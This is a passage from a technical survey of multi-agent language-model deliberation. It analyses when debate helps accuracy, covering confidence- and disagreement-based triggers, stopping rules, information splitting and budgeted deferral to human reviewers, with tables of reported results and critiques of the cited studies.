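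The choice of speaker also seems to matter less than one would expect from the design. In a separate test that held the moves fixed, Consilience's choice of speaker was slightly better than a fixed order on one measure and slightly worse on another. Removing the invitation for quiet agents to speak lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, while removing requests to explain disagreement made no difference on average.

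Consilience also has a safeguard that tries every move, scores the resulting discussions, and replaces the controller's choice if it scores too far below the best. A statistical guarantee limits how often the controller's proposals fall outside a calibrated margin. But the score is a weighted combination of the measures in step 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the group's answer is right. With four agents, trying four moves takes at least 20 model calls for each message the group keeps. The simplest controller averaged about 82% on HiddenBench without this safeguard, almost the same as with it.

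A coordinator can hurt a group's performance by asking questions that are too narrow. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong et al., 2026) built problems from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified the key facts needed to solve each one. On finance problems, two Qwen3 models did better when agents took turns than when a coordinator chose and questioned them. The gap was 17.8 points when each agent had one key fact and 31.4 points when one agent had all but one of them. In the second case, almost every agent with a key fact spoke, but the coordinator's narrow questions drew out only part of what the best-informed agent knew. Replacing the questions with a simple invitation to contribute eliminated the increase in the gap.

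### Whether to split the information

These tests divide the facts among agents by design, but an engineer can often give them all to one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a formal argument for doing so. As in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof about agents that share a prompt, messages can't add to the information they are based on. An ideal agent that reads everything therefore does at least as well as one that reads only the messages. In the example of the two candidates, the agent that reads everything would see the seven-to-four tally immediately.

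Real agents can overlook facts in a long prompt. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) objects that the argument assumes an agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that some tasks require separate contexts or tools. An organisation may also have to keep records separate for privacy.

Park and colleagues tested eight models to measure how much splitting information among agents reduces success. When teams received the key facts directly, divided among their members, their success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single agent given the same facts. It fell another 19.9 points when the teams had to find the facts in source documents. Only the first drop is due to splitting, since a single agent would also have to search the documents. The 22.9-point figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers used only problems that GPT-5.5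 had solved at least once when given every key fact.

On the travel problems, by contrast, groups with divided facts beat agents that had all of them. This doesn't show that dividing the facts helped, because the groups could work through the preferences over many messages, while the fully informed agents answered without discussion. Showing that would require giving a fully informed agent the same token budget as a group.

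If the private facts are short and the harness can read them all, it can copy them into every agent's prompt. The agents then have the same evidence, and a single agent or a vote may be enough.

Long documents require more selection of messages, because irrelevant ones can do harm. In one of Park and colleagues' tests on tax problems, some agents had source documents but none of the key facts. Removing their messages before the final decision raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%. Agents should therefore be free to report that they found nothing relevant. Agents that do find something need enough room to report it. Raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success on two sets of legal problems from 55.3% to 78.6%, and raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

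## Trigger-gated interaction

Most of the groups described so far discuss every question, including those their members have already answered correctly. In trigger-gated interaction, one agent or a few independent agents answer first, and discussion follows only if a measurable condition, the trigger, is met. This should save tokens on questions that need no discussion and keep the group from changing right answers to wrong ones.

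Designers use triggers to make four different decisions.

| Decision | Typical condition | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Start a debate | The first answer has low confidence | Other agents join in |
| Stop a debate | The last few rounds changed little | The group gives its current answer |
| Call in a dissenter | The agents agreed quickly on thin evidence | One agent raises objections |
| Hand over to a person | No answer is reliable enough after the last round | A person decides |

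The Catfish Agent is a dissenter of this kind. Consilience uses thresholds to choose each move in a discussion. Quick agreement can lead to opposite decisions, since it is a reason to skip a debate but also makes the Catfish Agent's challenges harsher.

A fair test compares gated debate with debate on every question and with a vote that uses the same average number of tokens. The most informative baseline keeps the trigger but uses the extra tokens for more independent samples instead of debate. If it does equally well, the benefit comes from identifying which questions need more computation, and the debate adds nothing.

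### When a debate is worth starting

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for a round of debate also applies to a single question, with *p* as the probability that the first answer is right and *c* and *s* as the correction and subversion rates. Debating the question raises expected accuracy only if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *ps*,

or equivalently if *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *s*). If *c* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.1, a debate helps only when the first answer has less than a 0.8 chance of being right.

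Suppose half of a system's questions are easy, with *p* = 0.95, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.55. Without debate, 75% of answers are right. Debate lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on the easy questions and raises it by 12.5 on the hard ones, so debating every question brings overall accuracy to 77.5%. Debating only the hard questions brings it to 81.25% with half as many debates. A trigger that fired on a random half of the questions would reach 76.25%.

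Tokens raise the bar further. If a debate costs *k* more than keeping the first answer, and a right answer is worth *v* more than a wrong one, the debate pays only if

(1 − *p*)*c* − *ps* > *k*/*v*.

If a debate costs 2 cents and a right answer is worth 40 cents, *k*/*v* is 0.05, and the break-even value of *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) report the counts needed to estimate these rates for a real system. They ran Liang and colleagues' debate procedure on every question in six tests, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, and recorded how often the debate changed a single agent's answer. The questions in the last three tests include images as well as text.

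| | First answer right (*p*) | Correction rate (*c*) | Subversion rate (*s*) | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 77% | 51% | 9% | 86% |
| MMLU | 87% | 52% | 5% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 71% | 67% | 20% | 77% |
| OKVQA | 88% | 42% | 4% | 92% |
| VQA-v2 | 78% | 41% | 7% | 85% |
| ScienceQA | 86% | 56% | 5% | 92% |

Average accuracy was below the break-even point on all six tests, so debating every question beat giving a single answer. A perfect trigger would have done better still by keeping every correction and avoiding every subversion, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 76.4% to 90.4%.

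In practice, a trigger has to estimate *p* from the first answers. But *c* and *s* also vary between questions. A second agent can correct an arithmetic slip more easily than a misconception both agents share, so a trigger that finds probable mistakes may not find the ones that debate can fix.

### Low confidence

The simplest trigger is the model's own confidence. In *Debate Only When Necessary*, Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025) measure it by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its response. If a model doesn't expose these probabilities, they ask it to state its confidence as a number. The harness accepts the first answer if its confidence score is above a threshold, which they chose from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and all three debate for one round, with a confidence score attached to each answer, before a vote. Each question takes one model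 call if the debate is skipped and six if it isn't.

| Average over five models | MuSR | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.8% | 75.1% |
| Vote of nine | 53.1% | 74.8% |
| Debate on every question (6 calls) | 53.3% | 76.0% |
| Gated debate (1.4 and 2.3 calls) | 54.7% | 76.1% |

The gated version matched or beat full debate with far fewer calls, but gating can't explain all of its lead over the single agent. With Llama-3.3 70B, it averaged 1.02 calls per question on MuSR, which means it debated about 3 of the 756 questions, yet it answered about 11 more correctly than the single agent did. On StrategyQA, it debated about three questions and answered five more correctly. Each debate can correct at most one answer, so some of the gain must come from differences in the first answers, perhaps because the prompts differed.

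In an ablation with Llama-3.1 8B on the 229 StrategyQA questions, never debating and always debating each gave 162 correct answers, and gated debate gave 163. Removing the confidence scores from the messages led to seven fewer correct answers, so this small test supports sharing confidence more than gating on it.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, June 2026) gives better evidence that debate affects uncertain and confident answers differently. Baba and Chudziak labelled pairs of statements from student essays by whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. One agent gives each label a probability. If the highest is no more than 0.70, two debaters argue for the two most likely labels and a judge decides. The researchers also ran the debate on every pair, so the effect on the confident pairs can be calculated by subtracting the results for the uncertain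 pairs from the total.

| First agent's confidence | Pairs | Labels changed for the better | Labels changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or lower | 332 | 84 | 48 |
| Above 0.70 | 2,075 | 165 | 188 |

Debate corrected far more labels than it made wrong among the uncertain pairs, but did slightly more harm than good among the others. The harm was clearest where the first agent strongly preferred one label. When the gap between its two most likely labels was above 0.8, debate changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse. Baba and Chudziak suggest that a debater forced to defend an unlikely label can come up with an argument plausible enough to mislead the judge.

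The gate raised macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) from 0.561 with full debate to 0.585, only slightly above the 0.578 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the first answers, sending the uncertain pairs straight to the stronger model might have worked as well as a debate. Baba and Chudziak also chose the threshold on the test pairs, and the results were sensitive to it. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48%, because the first agent had given 828 pairs a confidence in that range, and lowered the score to 0.571.

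### The least certain token

Averaging token probabilities over a whole response can hide a low probability in the final answer. If a solution has 199 tokens with probability 0.99 and a final digit with probability 0.40, the average is still 0.987. LASE, a system described in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks only the tokens of the final answer. Its trigger fires if the lowest token probability falls below one threshold, or if any token's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, rises above another.

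One agent, the leader, answers first and keeps control of the answer throughout. If the trigger fires, LASE brings in other agents one at a time:

1. A devil's advocate attacks the solution, and the leader revises it.
2. If the leader is still uncertain, a supporter offers hints without giving an answer, and the leader revises again.
3. If that isn't enough, an expert explains what the leader seems to be missing.

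The process ends as soon as the leader's new answer passes the confidence check. All the agents run the same model, so they differ only in their prompts and in how randomly they pick tokens.

The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems, with average tokens per question in brackets.

| | One agent | Vote of seven | Debate of three | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (0.7k) | 86.4% (5.2k) | 74.8% (11.8k) | 87.2% (1.1k) |
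| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest problems | 55.7% (1.0k) | 56.7% (7.4k) | 56.0% (20.3k) | 57.1% (1.8k) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1.0k) | 73.8% (7.3k) | 73.8% (16.1k) | 74.2% (1.8k) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest problems | 79.8% (1.6k) | 84.7% (11.7k) | 86.4% (29.1k) | 86.6% (2.6k) |

LASE scored slightly above the vote in every row while using less than a quarter of its tokens. Yoa and colleagues also ran LASE five times per question with Gemini and took a vote on the results, which scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with 5.4k tokens. The ordinary vote scored 86.4% with 5.2k tokens, eight fewer correct answers out of 500. They did not test a vote that drew extra samples only when the leader was uncertain, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocate and the supporters contribute.

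GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which is odd because MATH-500 mixes easy and hard problems. The prompts require a plain number as the answer, but some correct answers in such tests are expressions, so some of the errors LASE corrects may be formatting errors.

The confidence measure tracked accuracy. Across 2,000 answers from the two models, answers whose least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, while answers with a token below 0.50 were right 50.9% of the time. By the triggering inequality, debating the confident answers is worthwhile only if *s* is less than about 0.17 times *c*. Debating the uncertain answers is worthwhile unless *s* is almost as large as *c*.

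Yoa and colleagues prove that LASE's accuracy exceeds the leader's by at least

P(*U*) × *ρ* × *δ*,

where P(*U*) is the probability that the trigger fires, *ρ* is the probability that a peer then gives correct help, and *δ* is the improvement that such help brings. The proof assumes that uncertain answers get no worse on average when the help is not correct. That assumes away the main risk of subversion, so the formula describes how a gain would arise without showing that there will be one. The design does escape the martingale result, because only the leader updates and the conditions of that theorem no longer hold, but escaping it doesn't guarantee improvement either.

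### Signs of hesitation

Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often received high confidence scores, sometimes higher than those of right answers, and that even responses full of hedging could score well. Their system, iMAD, looks for uncertainty in the text rather than relying on the score alone.

A single agent first explains its answer, then has to argue for a plausible alternative, and finally chooses between them and states its confidence in each. The harness extracts 41 features from this response, including hedging words, contrasts, readability and the type of question. A small neural network turns these features and the stated confidence into a score between 0 and 1, and a debate starts if the score is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they did not use for testing.

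| | Vote of five | Always debate | iMAD | Harmful debates skipped | Corrections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| MMLU | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| GSM8K | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 11.3% | 2.9% |
| OKVQA | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| ScienceQA | 86.2% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

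The last two columns, which are shares of all questions, account for iMAD's advantage over constant debate. On GSM8K, for example, it avoided 11.3 points of damage and gave up 2.9 points of corrections, for a gain of 8.4. The debates it held were no better than before. On the other five tests, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so iMAD mainly saved tokens, using about 1,300 per question on MedQA compared with about 4,000 for constant debate.

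The GSM8K result may be unusual. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 71.3% of these school mathematics problems correctly on its own, but scored 88.4% in Yoa and colleagues' tests on reworded versions of similar problems. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens. If the limit cut some solutions short, the classifier could have learned to detect unfinished answers, which would be much easier than detecting bad reasoning.

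In Fan and colleagues' MedQA results, the hesitant answers that the classifier flagged were also easier for debate to change, whether they were right or wrong. Debate corrected 88% of the wrong answers that the classifier flagged but would have corrected only 31% of the wrong answers it let through. Debate also overturned 31% of the flagged right answers, compared with 7% of the unflagged ones. Debating the flagged answers still improved accuracy overall because most of them were wrong.

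The votes in these experiments may have been weaker than usual. Fan and colleagues and Eo and colleagues both report a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most probable token, so repeated samples are almost identical. If the voting samples were also drawn at zero, they contained few different answers, which would explain why Eo and colleagues' vote of nine did no better on average than a single agent on StrategyQA.

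### Disagreement among first answers

With several independent answers, a trigger can measure how much they differ. SELENE, the system that Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SELENE*, built at Amazon, starts a debate if either of two quantities exceeds its threshold. One is the average distance between the embeddings of the agents' reasoning and answers. The other is the average mismatch between the confidence *cᵢ* that agent *i* states and the confidence implied by its token probabilities:

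*M* = (1/*N*) Σ |*cᵢ* − *σ*(*ℓᵢ*)|,

where *N* is the number of agents, *ℓᵢ* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the answer, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The mismatch should reveal agents that claim more certainty than they have.

As printed, the formula doesn't do this. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so *σ*(*ℓᵢ*) is at most 0.5, and an agent that is fully certain on both measures still gets a mismatch of 0.5. Verma and colleagues give an easy question about Mount Everest as an example, with a mismatch of 0.05, which is possible only if the agents' average stated confidence was at most 0.55. Their code presumably uses a different conversion, but an engineer could not rebuild the trigger from the published rule.

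SELENE skipped the debate on 58% of questions in BoolQ and 43% in CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Skipping these debates and using a judge that rates each answer against three versions of the evidence cut the cost from 3.7 times that of a single answer to 1.9 times. Accuracy on BoolQ was 84.9%, compared with 83.8% for a system that debated every question.

The improvement in accuracy must come from the new judge rather than the gate, because answers to skipped questions were about 1.5 points less accurate than those of the system that always debated. A good gate should skip the questions whose first answers are most reliable, but answers to the skipped BoolQ questions were right only 82.1% of the time, less often than SELENE's answers overall.

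*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* examines disagreement as a trigger in more detail. It starts with a vote among three samples from a small model, with a moderated debate between two agents as the alternative. The questions come from MuSiQue and require combining facts from several passages. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with rates calculated from the published counts.

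| The three votes | Questions | Vote right | Wrong votes corrected by debate | Right votes spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Debate corrected about a quarter of wrong votes whether or not the samples agreed. It helped when all three samples differed mainly because the vote was rarely right, so debate had few right answers to spoil. In terms of the inequality, disagreement helps estimate *p* but gives almost no information about *c*, so it identifies questions where debate can do little harm rather than those where it is especially useful. With Ministral 3 8B, debate again helped overall only when all three differed, but by a smaller margin.

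Of the 47 helpful debates, 31 followed votes in which at least two samples agreed, including 17 that followed unanimous votes. (The abstract says 66% followed unanimous votes, but these counts give 36%.) A trigger based on disagreement can't separate these questions from the ones where debate does harm, because their votes look the same.

Debating only when all three votes differed scored 45.0% with Llama, compared with 43.7% for always debating. With Ministral it scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for always voting. Neither difference was statistically significant. Choosing perfectly between the vote and the debate would have scored 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral, so the trigger achieved 11% and 19% of the possible gain. Debate generated several times as many tokens as the vote, although both had the same limit.

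The researchers asked Llama to criticise its own unanimous answers by giving one reason why each might be wrong, then deciding whether to change it. Llama changed all 127, including the 66 that were right, so its decisions did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fan and colleagues used self-criticism more successfully, but they had a stronger model and relied on a classifier that took the whole response as input, rather than on the model's own decision.

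### Confident mistakes and borrowed thresholds

An uncertainty trigger cannot start a debate about a wrong answer that looks certain. In Yoa and colleagues' tests, about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong. They argue that skipping debate on these mistakes is a reasonable trade-off, because a confident leader resists feedback and supporters running the same model tend to share its blind spots. If so, *c* is low for these mistakes and a debate would rarely fix them. A checker that runs a different model, looks up a source or executes code could have a better chance. Designers could estimate how many correctable mistakes the trigger misses by running debates on a small random sample of the skipped questions.

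Thresholds can also fail on a new model or task. Fan and colleagues ran Eo and colleagues' confidence gate at a fixed threshold of 0.8, without tuning it for their six tests, and it scored below constant debate on all of them. Verma and colleagues warn that their thresholds may need adjusting for other models. LASE's accuracy was less sensitive to the threshold. With GPT-4.1-mini, raising its probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 doubled the share of questions that triggered interaction, from 21.4% to 42.8%, while accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 75.1%. Accuracy was stable partly because interaction made little difference, since the single agent scored 73.0%.

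### Knowing when to stop

A stopping trigger decides whether another round is worth its cost. The usual fixed limit ends some debates too early and prolongs others after the agents have nothing new to add. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, propose a moderator that monitors progress instead. Their system, MACI, has two agents running different models, each of which gives probabilities for the possible answers and cites evidence. After every round, the moderator measures:

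- how far apart the agents' probabilities are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap
- how much the entropy of their combined probabilities has fallen
- how relevant their evidence is, and how much of it they both cite
- how well they argue, as scored by models from other families

When progress slows, the moderator tells the agents to be less combative and raises the standard for evidence. The debate ends once disagreement and entropy have both barely fallen for several rounds, provided the evidence is good enough.

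In one case, GPT-4o first gave dengue fever a 60% probability, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 60% to an unspecified viral infection. The distance between their probabilities fell from 0.56 in the first round to 0.37 in the second and 0.02 in the third, after which the debate stopped, having correctly settled on dengue.

Across 1,500 cases with free-text diagnoses, MACI was right 77.8% of the time and used 18,400 tokens per case. A vote among 20 answers scored 73.9% with 92,300 tokens, and a debate that stayed equally combative throughout scored 74.1% with 22,600. Voting is at a disadvantage here because votes can split among more than 100 possible diagnoses. Chang and Chang say voting typically suffices for multiple-choice questions with up to five options.

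The stopping rule probably contributed more to the savings than to the accuracy. MACI averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 3.3 for the other debate. Removing the evidence filter lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and keeping the agents combative lowered it by 3.9, but no ablation replaced the stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds. Levelling off also doesn't prove that an answer is right. If two agents share a mistake from the start, they have no disagreement to resolve, so the debate ends early with the wrong answer unless the evidence check catches the mistake.

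### Handing over to a person

For some decisions, a system should be able to give no answer at all. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, let the user set a budget for wrong actions, meaning the largest acceptable probability that the system acts on its own and is wrong. Three agents running different models debate for up to four rounds, and after each round the harness does the following:

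1. It averages the agents' probabilities and notes two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up.
2. It finds past debates with known answers that had similar numbers at the same round.
3. It calculates how often the leading answer was right in those debates, then subtracts a margin for error.
4. If the result is above a threshold, the system acts. If not, the debate continues, and after the last round the case goes to a person.

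The cautious estimate in step 3 is

*q* − *b* − √(ln(*TK*/*δ*) / 2*k*),

where *q* is the share of the *k* similar debates in which the leading answer was right, and *b* allows for those debates not being exactly alike. *T* is the number of rounds, *K* is the number of values of *k* that the harness tries, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the estimate is too high. With four rounds, three values of *k* and *δ* = 0.03, the last term is 0.08 for 512 similar debates and 0.15 for 128. To act when the threshold is 90%, the system therefore needs at least 512 similar debates with the leading answer right in about 98% of them, even if *b* is zero.

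| | Budget for wrong actions | Error if it always answered | Questions it answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% |

The system answered much more accurately than it would have without deferring. It used only 9% to 12% of its budget on these tests, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, but this is not independent evidence of safety. Every budget was larger than the error from answering everything, so the system could not have exceeded it by much. The researchers had also chosen the budgets so that usage stayed at or below 10% on part of the training data.

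Agreement reached by discussion is a weak guide to when a case needs human review, so unanimity would have been a poor replacement for the estimate. All three agents agreed on 93.6% of LogiQA questions, and at least 19% of those answers were wrong. The system partly compensates for this by comparing each debate only with others at the same round.

A much simpler rule, a threshold on the leading answer's probability, worked about as well. When Wang and colleagues tuned it to answer the same share of questions, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of their method's on all four tests. They say they aimed to turn a stated budget into a rule before deployment, with explicit assumptions, rather than to beat tuned thresholds. One assumption is that new cases resemble the past debates, so a clinic that changed its models or began to see different patients would need to collect new debates with known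 answers before relying on the estimate again.
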